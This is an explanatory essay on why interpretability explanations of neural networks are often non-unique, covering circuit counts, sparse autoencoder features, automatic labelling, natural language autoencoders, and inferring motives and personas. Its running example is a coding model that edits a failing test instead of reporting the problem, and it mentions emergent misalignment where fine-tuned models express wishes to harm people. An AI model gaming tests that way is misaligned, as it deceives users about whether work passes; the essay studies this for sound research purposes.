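### Every explanation of a very small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched exhaustively for explanations that fit equally well. They trained small networks on logic tasks such as XOR, where the output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to try every circuit.

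They followed two strategies that interpretability researchers use. In one, the researcher first finds a circuit, a part of the network that does the task by itself, and then looks for a logic gate that matches each neuron in it. In the main example, 85 circuits did the task perfectly, and each had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

The other strategy is causal abstraction, in which researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that match its variables. The team tried two algorithms on the same network, and both achieved perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. There were 159 ways to place them in the network.

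Another XOR network from the paper shows how a single circuit can have so many interpretations. One of its hidden neurons is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one input is 1, and least active when both are 1. If the researcher counts only the highest level as "on", the neuron computes "neither input is 1". If she also counts the middle level, it computes "the inputs are not both 1". A second neuron can be read in the same two ways, and the explanation of the circuit works whichever neuron is given which role. This circuit has 24 interpretations in all.

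Part of this variety arises because the candidate set allowed only variables with two values. A variable with three values, such as the number of inputs that are 1, would cover both interpretations of the neuron.

Some of the explanations are also not real rivals. The team tested 56 formulas for XOR on this second network, and four of them fit. Two of the four use "at least one input is 1, and not both" and "it is not the case that both inputs are 1 or neither is". These formulas use the same neurons to make the same distinctions, with the labels 0 and 1 reversed. The other two are related in the same way, and each contains a redundant step. But the network does have some real redundancy, because two different neurons can each serve as "at least one input is 1", much like A and B.

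Larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm.

Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models are far larger than these networks but also do far more tasks, so it is hard to predict which effect would be stronger. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They had made those layers only three neurons wide so that they could search them. They don't claim that their counts apply to language models, but argue that anyone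 who thinks the problem disappears at scale needs to show why.

### Different circuits in language models

Researchers can search a language model for a second circuit that differs from the first, though nobody can list every circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this for the indirect-object task on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The search included a penalty for reusing connections it had already selected.

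The team found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96 connections. Each circuit ranked the correct name higher in every test sentence when the team set all the other connections to zero. The paper describes the overlap as close to chance. The overlap is very small, but it is about twice the 46 or so connections that two random selections of those sizes would share, given the model's total of roughly 32,500.

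Chen and colleagues then found 20 good circuits, and the set of connections they all shared kept shrinking. One circuit had only three connections, and the team could still find good circuits after removing any one of them. They conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid ones and that researchers should stop calling it "the" mechanism.

One of their results is a reason for some caution about this conclusion. When they removed only the first circuit, the model's accuracy fell to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though the remaining network still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. If the second circuit were an independent way of doing the task, one might expect the model to still be able to do it. Perhaps the 96 shared connections are crucial, or perhaps the other connections interfere with the second circuit. A circuit that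 works when the rest of the network is switched off may not do the same job in normal operation.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied whether different circuits perform different computations. Their main task was copying, where the model has to produce "D" after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". They sorted tokens into four groups by how common they were in the training data, added a control group, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

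The circuits for common and rare tokens contained different connections, which researchers would usually take as evidence of different mechanisms. The team tested the connections specific to each group on all the groups. A circuit specialised for rare tokens should do better on rare tokens, but the connections helped broadly across groups. The connections that most groups shared were also enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

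A negative result like this is convincing only if the test could have found a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components, and found that their method detected the difference. On the copying task, the method could have missed advantages below about 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model. It also didn't test for specialisation within a component.

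The two papers are compatible, because Chen and colleagues deliberately made their circuits differ, while Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the search normally and found a common core. Two lists of connections can differ a lot and still describe the same computation, so a researcher should test whether two circuits function differently before counting them as rival explanations.

How she evaluates the circuits also matters. If the search selects even one of a component's outgoing connections, many studies keep all of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Circuits tested this way look more faithful than they are, and differences between them are harder to see.

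### Autoencoders that differ only in their random seed

For sparse autoencoders, the easiest way to look for another explanation is to train again with a different seed. Features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They did this once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

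Two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M had about 32,000 features each, and 42% of the features in one had a close match in the other. The figure was 30% for the larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B. When the team trained nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written description predicted its activity well (a score of 0.865, where 1 is perfect). Its closest counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of longer words. A researcher who trained only that autoencoder might never have considered the citation feature.

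The overlap fell with a larger dictionary or more features active at once, and rose with longer training. It was also higher for autoencoders with an older training objective than for the TopK design.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the training objective, which has many local optima, solutions that no small change improves. Some local optima may fit better than others, so a change in features between seeds doesn't prove that the task is non-identifiable. The change does mean that a researcher who trains one autoencoder sees only one of several possible lists of features. She can report how many seeds produced the feature she relies on.

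### Simplicity and other tie-breakers

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler or more unified one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose doing this systematically for neural networks. They begin with two teams that published apparently valid explanations of how the same model performed the same algorithmic task, but described inconsistent mechanisms. They argue that researchers should choose between explanations by their explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

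They treat simplicity as one of the most important virtues but acknowledge that its measures can rank explanations differently. Parsimony counts the entities in an explanation, while conciseness counts the bits needed to write it down. Suppose one autoencoder explains an activation with 10 features from a dictionary of about a million, and another uses 12 from a dictionary of about a thousand. The first explanation is more parsimonious but less concise. Naming a feature takes about 20 bits in the larger dictionary and about 10 in the smaller, so the first explanation needs about 200 bits and the second about 120, leaving aside the strengths of the features. A third measure, complexity, is the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation.

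Another virtue comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who argued that a good explanation is hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this with a score:

hv(E) = log(probability of the data given E) − complexity of E

An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit gives it a higher score. In the two-pathway network, let complexity be the number of components, and let the data be runs without interventions. A alone gives the data a probability of 1, so its score is log 1 − 1 = −1. Adding B would lower the score to −2, and removing A would make the data impossible. A alone is therefore hard to vary, and so is B alone. The full circuit is not hard to vary, even though the interventions single it out.

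No other preference of this kind can break the tie. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any measure that treats the two names alike must give both circuits the same score. The researcher could choose the one that comes first alphabetically, but she would learn nothing about the network by doing so.

Exact symmetry between two pathways is probably rare in trained networks. One will usually be slightly simpler, so a tie-breaker based on simplicity will select it, but the difference may be trivial. Méloux and colleagues ask whether anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it contains one more node. In their experiments, preferring simpler explanations didn't narrow them to one.

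Explanatory virtues are more useful when they lead a researcher to new evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi value fruitfulness, meaning success on data that wasn't available when the explanation was formed. Such data can separate candidate explanations if it includes a case where their predictions differ. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value explanations that account for several behaviours with the same parts. If other behaviours depend on A but not on B, the evidence no longer supports both equally.

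They consider compact proofs promising. A compact proof uses an explanation to derive a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy, and the explanation is better if the guarantee is stronger and the proof takes less computation. In the two-pathway network, knowing only that A copies the input is enough to guarantee the right output when X is 1. When X is 0, B could still turn the output on, so the proof must also show that B is 0. The full circuit therefore gives a stronger guarantee than A alone. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models this way.

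A developer can also reduce the number of candidate explanations before training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe an 8-billion-parameter model from their company, Guide Labs. They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and added a module near the model's output that expresses each prediction as a sum of contributions from concepts and a remainder. An analyst can then read off a concept's contribution without fitting a map after training. But the concepts depend on how the company built the library, and the sum doesn't show how the earlier layers computed them, so different circuits could still explain that computation equally well.

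### Realists and pragmatists

Several explanations may still fit equally well after all of this. A realist believes that the network carries out one particular algorithm and that an explanation should identify it, so she takes a tie to mean that the evidence is incomplete. A pragmatist thinks an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control the network, so several can be good at once.

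Méloux and colleagues give a similar example from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying entities but make identical predictions. They also point to the dispute over interpretability illusions, in which Wu and colleagues defended their method partly by arguing that its explanations still allow prediction and manipulation.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a pragmatic position, but argues that identifiability matters even more for realists, because they can't claim to have found the true algorithm unless the evidence singles it out.

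Pragmatists can't ignore ties either. In the two-pathway network, either A or B alone is enough to predict ordinary outputs. But if someone wants to stop the behaviour and disables only A, because her circuit leaves out B, the behaviour will continue. A pragmatist needs to say what the explanation is for and check that the remaining explanations lead to the same conclusions for that purpose.

Explanations that agree today may also disagree later. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a result about models that predict outcomes from data. Suppose an explanation performs within ε₀ of the true model on current data, but there is a group of cases on which its average loss is higher by at least δ. If a share λ of future data comes specifically from that group, and the rest is like the current data, then:

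extra loss on future data ≥ λδ − ε₀

For example, if the explanation loses an extra 0.5 on a rare type of case, and these cases grow to 20% of the data, the explanation's disadvantage rises from at most 0.01 to at least 0.09.

Li recommends combining explanations that perform about equally well, and reports that this improves predictions on tasks such as forecasting which customers will leave. This pragmatic solution concerns patterns in data, not mechanisms inside networks. It isn't obvious how to combine circuits that fit about equally well. Bayat Makou and colleagues got good results by keeping only the connections that most circuits share. But that method would fail in the two-pathway network, where the circuits A alone and B alone share no connections and the right answer includes both.

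### Reporting the survivors

Realists and pragmatists can publish the same list of tied explanations even if they interpret it differently. For the two-pathway network without interventions, both would report that either pathway is enough and that the data fit both. Before publishing the list, a researcher should merge explanations that differ only in their labels and test whether the others differ in what they compute.

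She should also describe an experiment that would distinguish between the remaining explanations. In the test-editing case, the model might edit the test because it recognises a contradiction, or it might edit whatever file the error message names. It might also need both triggers, or either might be enough. To find out, she can replace the contradictory test with a correct but difficult one, and she can remove the file name from the message.

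| Change | Contradiction matters | File name matters | Both are needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct test, message names the file | No edit | Edit | No edit | Edit |
| Contradictory test, message names no file | Edit | No edit | No edit | Edit |
| Correct test, message names no file | No edit | No edit | No edit | No edit |

The first two changes are enough to distinguish all four explanations. The third checks the list itself, because if the model still edits the test, none of the four is complete. A real model's behaviour varies between runs, so the researcher would compare how often it edits the test and decide in advance how large a difference counts. Many different reward functions can produce the same behaviour, so even a clear result wouldn't establish what the model was trying to achieve.

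A researcher who finds no rival explanations should report how she searched for them. Repeating the search with the same settings is a weak test. A search that uses new seeds or penalises overlap with the first result is more likely to find a different explanation, if one exists.

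## Testing the name given to a feature

An explanation that uses a sparse autoencoder feature also depends on the label someone gave it, and more than one label can fit the same evidence. Suppose a feature is active whenever the coding model reads one of the contradictory tests in the test-editing case. "Contradictory tests", "failing tests" and "test files" would all fit what the researcher has seen, but only the first supports the explanation that the model recognised a faulty test.

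### How automatic labelling works

A dictionary may contain more than 100,000 features, so language models usually write the labels. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for single neurons. It used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to sparse autoencoders. The method has four steps.

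1. Run the model on a large sample of text and record where the feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens.
2. Show some of the activating texts to a language model, called the explainer, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short label. Many researchers use only the texts with the strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues showed 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each.
3. Give the label and some new texts to a scorer, which is also a language model, and have it predict where the feature is active.
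4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

In one example, a feature was active in phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat". The explainer's label described words for movement or change, "often indicating a return, reversal, or shift in position".

Scorers can make several kinds of prediction. Paulo and colleagues compared five scoring schemes with human ratings of 81 labels.

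| Scheme | The scorer's task | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict how strongly each token activates the feature | 0.60 |
| Detection | Say whether a text activates the feature at all | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Say whether the marked tokens in a text are the ones that activate the feature | 0.69 |
| Surprisal | Predict the text itself, which a good label should make easier if the text activates the feature | 0.34 |
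| Embedding | Measure how similar the text is to the label | 0.32 |

These correlations show which schemes agree with people, but people may also find a wrong label convincing. Detection and fuzzing cost at most a fifth as much as simulation, which Bills and colleagues used, and the two catch different mistakes. Suppose a feature is active on the word "the" only in legal documents, but its label is "the word 'the'". A scorer could do well at fuzzing by picking out the right word, but it would do badly at detection because almost every text contains that word.

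### What a score of 90% means

Scorers often get equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), for example, uses 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 random texts that don't. Suppose a scorer using the feature's label flags 45 of the 50 activating texts and wrongly flags 5 of the others. Its accuracy is 90%. SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, reports this kind of accuracy as its interpretability score, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025).

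Now suppose the researcher uses the same label on a corpus of 10,000 texts, of which 1% activate the feature.

| Measure | Scoring set of 100 texts | Corpus of 10,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Activating texts that the scorer flags (recall) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Other texts that it wrongly flags | 5 of 50 (10%) | 990 of 9,900 (10%) |
| Predictions that are right (accuracy) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 9,000 of 10,000 (90%) |
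| Flagged texts that activate the feature (precision) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 90 of 1,080 (8%) |

Precision falls from 90% to 8% because there are now 99 non-activating texts for every activating one. Accuracy stays at 90%, but a scorer that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time.

Recall matters when a researcher sees that the feature is active and concludes that the text fits the label, and the 90% figure supports that conclusion. Precision matters when she sees a text that fits the label and concludes that the feature is active, and this conclusion will usually be wrong. If the scorer applied the label correctly, a developer who used the feature as an alarm for contradictory tests would therefore miss most of them. But the scorer may have misjudged some texts, which a researcher could check by reading a sample of those it wrongly flagged.

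Real features can be much rarer. According to Paulo and colleagues, a feature activates in less than 0.01% of contexts. At that rate, the same label would have a precision of less than 0.1%.

Fifty random texts are also too few to establish high precision. If 1% of the corpus activates the feature, the scorer can wrongly flag only about 0.9% of the other texts for half of its flags to be correct. Even if it wrongly flags none of the 50 texts, its true rate of wrong flags could plausibly be almost 6%, which would mean a precision of about 14%. The researcher would need about 330 texts with no wrong flags to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.9%.

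### Plausible names that turned out to be wrong

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) was an early warning about labels based on the strongest activations. In questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates. In novels, they described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher with only one of these datasets would probably have been confident in her label.

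The team then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained the sentences with the strongest activations or random ones. Two annotators both found a pattern for 80% of neurons, compared with 14% of random sets. But they also found one for 82% of random directions in activation space, so a clear pattern is weak evidence that the network uses a direction to represent something. According to the team, BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction often resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies a different part of the space, so the pattern changes from one dataset to another.

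Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of Bills and colleagues' labels, all with scores of at least 0.8. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 write new sentences containing examples of it, and the neuron was active on 64% of the examples on average. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated each neuron, and only 50% of it fitted the label. For instance, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

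The original scores did not reflect these errors because they were based on only ten texts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The label correctly predicts the five strongest texts, so the mistake shows up only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in 1,000 contains it, the chance of that is about 0.5%.

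These studies tested older models, and neither used sparse autoencoders. Paulo and colleagues found a related problem in autoencoders trained on newer models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Labels based only on the strongest activations were precise but often failed on texts that activated the feature weakly. Labels based on the whole range of activations covered more of these texts but were sometimes too broad to be useful. A researcher who scored labels only on the strongest activations would miss the failures on weakly activating texts.

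Labels are easier to test when there are known answers to compare them with. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied a model that predicts protein structures, a field where biologists have annotated many of the relevant categories. The paper checked the amino acid type named in each label separately from the structural or functional context. Five labels failed on context, although two of those failures were based on only four and seven examples. The judge that scored the labels had mainly detected the amino acid, so its scores gave little support to the rest of the label. Nobody has comparable annotations for most of what a language model might represent.

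### What activates a feature and what the feature does

People often read a name as two claims, one about which inputs activate the feature and one about its effect on the output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It could cause the model to capitalize the next word, or it could help count sentences. "Full stops" would accurately describe the inputs in both cases, but a researcher couldn't predict from it what happens if she turns the neuron off.

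Researchers test the first claim by using the label to predict activations on texts that weren't used to write it. They test the second by changing the feature and checking whether the output changes as the label predicts. Huang and colleagues ran this second kind of test with swaps like those for the carry. If certain neurons represent the year, copying their values from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001.

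Choosing neurons by their GPT-4 labels worked about as well as choosing them at random on most tasks. Only the labels for numbers did better. Neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words had much stronger effects, so the labels had missed neurons with the right effect. The team found no task where changing a single neuron produced the predicted behaviour, perhaps partly because networks spread concepts over many neurons.

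A feature can also have a clear effect without a clear set of inputs. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. The label for its inputs had a detection score of only 0.6, not far above chance. To score names for such effects, they had a scorer read text from the normal model and from the altered one, then measured how much more probable the name seemed after the altered model's text. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this measure on average, so a good score on one test doesn't imply a good score on the other.

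### Why successful steering does not establish a name

Strong enough steering can make the model produce much the same output whatever the prompt. That output may be easy to name, but it reveals little about what the feature normally does. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength, measured by how far they shift the model's output probabilities. They also compare the results with those for features from a randomly initialised autoencoder and for randomly assigned names. The real features and names score higher, which supports the method.

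The results of moderate steering can still fit several names. Suppose that strengthening the supposed "contradictory tests" feature makes the model edit tests more often. This would also happen if the feature stood for "edit this file" or "the user permits changes". To distinguish between these names, the researcher could steer the model while asking it whether a correct test is faulty. It should say yes more often if the first name is right, but there is no reason to expect this if either of the others is. She could also steer it during a task with no tests. If it edits other files more often, the first name is probably wrong or incomplete.

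Steering also doesn't show that the feature contributed to the original edit. To show that, she would have to check that the feature was active at the time and that removing it makes the edit less likely. Even then, the result would support only the claim about the output, and she would still need to test the name on inputs.

### Descriptions in free text

Some newer methods have a language model describe activations directly instead of labelling features one by one. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Training used about a million examples. Without further training, the oracles could also examine fine-tuned versions of the original model.

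*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two models trained together at Anthropic. The verbalizer turns an activation into a written description, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. The verbalizer gets a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original. For three Claude models, the reconstructions explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

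An unrestricted description can suggest explanations that no one had listed beforehand. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as probably a native Russian speaker, so the researchers looked for faulty training data. They found translated prompts paired with untranslated answers. This is good evidence for the descriptions because the search could have found nothing.

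However, many specific claims in the descriptions are false. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer mentioned a source that doesn't appear in the text. General themes were more reliable than details, and so were claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking conclusions with other methods. But they could test reliability only for claims about the text. The same patterns may not hold for claims about the model's reasoning, which are the ones an auditor most wants to check.

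Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that accurate reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that the description is true. Suppose the verbalizer mentioned the same king whenever it received an activation from a text about Korean history. The reconstructor could learn to associate the king's name with such activations and reconstruct them well, even if none of the texts mentioned him.

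Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that reconstruction can improve while the descriptions become less useful. They trained autoencoders on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and tested whether the descriptions revealed how the model solved maths problems, or when the author of a text had lived. Performance on both tests improved early in training and then declined, while reconstruction kept improving.

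Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used edited descriptions for steering. Opus 4.6 was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme then changed as intended about half the time. This might only mean that the edit made words like "mouse" more likely.

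A second experiment makes that less plausible. A prompt asked for an odd number but included a hint that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers carried a penalty, without telling the model to choose an odd number. Steering with this edit produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector. The researchers conclude that the description captured a belief of the model. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector may work like a new instruction in the prompt. The experiment shows that something at the point where the vector is added affects the choice, but the result would probably have been the same if the model represented the instructions and had no belief about them.

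### Whether the descriptions come from the activations

A description might be accurate only because the describing model inferred it from the prompt. The model can do this without seeing the prompt, because activations preserve much of the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model's prompt, usually without training. LIT, an older relative of activation oracles, trains a model to answer questions about activations.

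On a common benchmark, with questions such as which currency a country uses, LIT answered 64% correctly for Llama 3.1 8B, while Patchscopes answered 38%. The same Llama model scored 64% when given only the text and the question, so a high score on this benchmark is not evidence that a method reveals anything beyond the text. The team also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and answers based on the reconstructions matched LIT on most topics.

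Li and colleagues then taught a target model facts about invented people that no other model could know. Both methods scored zero on every type of question. After the team also taught the describing model about such people, LIT's accuracy rose to between 15% and 33%, depending on the question. But LIT did about as well (12% to 45%) on activations from a target model that had never learned these facts, so the describing model must have been using its own knowledge.

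That second result is more convincing. The zeros may have another cause. A simple probe on the activations reached only 18% to 38%, so the facts may have been hard to recover by any method. Both methods are also older than natural language autoencoders, and the models were small. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says that oracles are still hard to evaluate because they can reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that. It also lists vague and invented answers among their faults.

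Bazzani and Mossing offer some contrary evidence. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the text itself, so a poorly worded question can't explain the difference. This suggests that the activations contain information the model doesn't report when asked.

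The text still contains the information, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. The verbalizer also has extensive training that the ordinary Qwen model lacks, which may have made it better at drawing such conclusions. A stronger comparison would give a similarly trained copy of Qwen the text instead of the activations.

Knowing what a model has inferred about its input is also different from knowing why it acted. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions revealed that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that natural language autoencoders and several similar tools were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour. In the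 test-editing case, a description such as "the model knows the test is wrong" may therefore be a useful hypothesis, but the researcher still has to change the test and see how the model behaves.

### Making the tests harder

Random texts are usually too easy for a scorer. The table shows what the three labels for the test-editing feature predict.

| Text | "Contradictory tests" | "Failing tests" | "Test files" |
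|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory test that fails | Active | Active | Active |
| Correct test that fails | Inactive | Active | Active |
| Correct test that passes | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| Recipe | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

If the scorer sees only contradictory tests and recipes, all three labels get the same score, but the near misses in the middle rows separate them. Researchers should score every rival label on the same texts and include a random label as a baseline. The high label scores for partly random autoencoders are another reason not to rely on a single score.

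Researchers can also find near misses automatically. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests labels on up to 50 texts that don't activate the feature but activate another feature with a similar direction. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) addresses the related problem of one label fitting many features. It proposes scoring a label on how well it distinguishes its feature from similar ones, though the score depends on how the researcher defines "similar". Near misses are harder to construct for features named after personas, because it is less clear what should count as a near miss.

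The scoring set should include weak activations as well as strong ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* draws examples from each quarter of the activation range, while *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has the scorer predict how strongly a text activates the feature. Reporting a separate score for each level of activation would show at which levels a label fails. Using different models as explainer and scorer is also sensible, since two copies of the same model may share an idiosyncratic reading of a label. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, two models from different companies each write labels and score the other's.

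To account for base rates, the researcher can measure how often the feature is active in the texts she cares about and use that figure to calculate precision. She can also estimate precision directly, as Huang and colleagues did, by collecting texts that fit the label and counting how many activate the feature. If a language model writes these texts, they may be unusually clear examples, so some should come from the corpus.

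For free-text descriptions, the most important comparison is with a model given the prompt but not the activations. It should get the same questions and, where possible, similar training. The researcher can also repeat Li and colleagues' control by describing activations from a model that lacks the knowledge in question. If the descriptions stay the same, they don't reflect the target model's knowledge.

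## Explaining behaviour by motives and personas

People often explain a model's behaviour by attributing a motive or persona to it. These explanations are easy to understand because people describe each other in the same terms. They are harder to test than feature labels because a motive doesn't belong to any particular part of the network. Researchers usually infer motives from the model's behaviour, including the reasoning it writes before it acts.

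### One choice and three motives

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone doesn't fix what an agent wants. They were writing about human preferences, but the proof applies to any agent. It uses three terms:

- A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, with higher numbers for what the agent wants more.
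- A policy π says which action the agent takes in each situation.
- A planner p turns a reward function into a policy. It includes all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes.

A planner p and a reward function R together explain the behaviour, given as a policy π, if p(R) = π. By the theorem, some planner satisfies this equation for any policy and any reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π satisfies it.

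If a coding model edits a failing test when it could have reported the problem to the user, at least three explanations fit its behaviour.

| Explanation | Reward for A | Reward for B | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks A, well | 1 | 0 | Picks the action with the highest reward | A |
| Seeks B, badly | −1 | 0 | Picks the action with the lowest reward | A |
| Follows a rule with no goal | 0 | 0 | Always picks A | A |

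Observing the model in more situations doesn't tell us which explanation is right. The proof already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy and can predict every choice. If the model reports the problem in some other situation, B has the higher reward there under the first explanation and the lower reward under the second. Both explanations still fit, because reversing both the reward and the planner never changes the behaviour.

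Experiments can still establish the policy. A researcher who makes the test file read-only learns what the model does in that situation, which is enough for some purposes. The theorem concerns the further step of dividing the policy into the model's goals and how well it pursues them.

A wrong division can harm anyone who acts on it. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, without knowing the reward, no one has a strategy that guarantees a loss smaller than half the worst possible one. Suppose someone has to choose A or B on the agent's behalf, and the true rewards are −1 for A and 1 for B. If she chooses A, she loses 2 compared with choosing B. If she tosses a coin, she loses 1 on average, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller average loss when the rewards are unknown.

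### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

It is natural to reply that "seeks B, badly" is a perverse explanation and that a simpler one should win. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Applying a planner to a reward function gives the policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy itself:

K(p, R) ≥ K(π) − c

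Here c is a small constant. All three explanations in the table come close to this limit, because a few lines of code can build each of them from the policy. For example, "give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does" produces the first one. They argue that a realistic explanation will usually be longer, because it also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are wants and which are mistakes. Reversing a realistic explanation adds only a few lines, so simplicity can't distinguish it from its opposite either.

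This argument is less rigorous than the theorem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the realistic explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore state their results only for "reasonable" languages, a term that nobody has defined precisely.

What does settle the matter is an extra assumption about the reward or the planner, which they call a normative assumption. A common one is that the agent is noisily rational, meaning that it chooses better options more often:

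P(A) ÷ P(B) = exp(value of A − value of B)

If the model edits the test in 90 of 100 runs and reports the problem in 10, the ratio is 9, and A is worth about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9) more than B. This rules out "seeks B, badly" only because of the assumption. If the model regularly overlooks the option of reporting a problem, that oversight will appear in the formula as a preference for A.

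A researcher can also study the planner in cases where she thinks she knows the goal. If the model reliably reports faulty tests when asked, it is implausible that it tried to report the fault and failed. This inference assumes that the model pursued the stated goal when asked and that its skill carries over. Both assumptions are reasonable, but she should state them. The theorem doesn't cover evidence from inside the network, though researchers have to interpret that too.

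### The persona selection model

A persona is a stronger assumption than a single motive because it ties together many wants, beliefs and habits. If a model behaves like a particular character, we can use one of its behaviours to help predict others.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out a general version of this idea, which it credits to several earlier writers. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a language model learns to predict a vast amount of text. To do this well, it has to model the people and fictional characters in the text. In the next stage, called post-training, the developer trains it further on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant. According to the persona selection model, post-training mainly refines this character, and the character's traits largely determine how the AI assistant behaves.

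This gives a rule for predicting the effects of training. Training the Assistant on a response should make it more like the sort of character who would give that response.

Emergent misalignment is one of the main pieces of evidence for the persona selection model. When researchers trained language models to write insecure code, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. In a related experiment, models trained to use archaic names for birds said that the United States had 38 states. The persona selection model explains both results by saying that, in each case, a writer who does the first thing is more likely to do the second.

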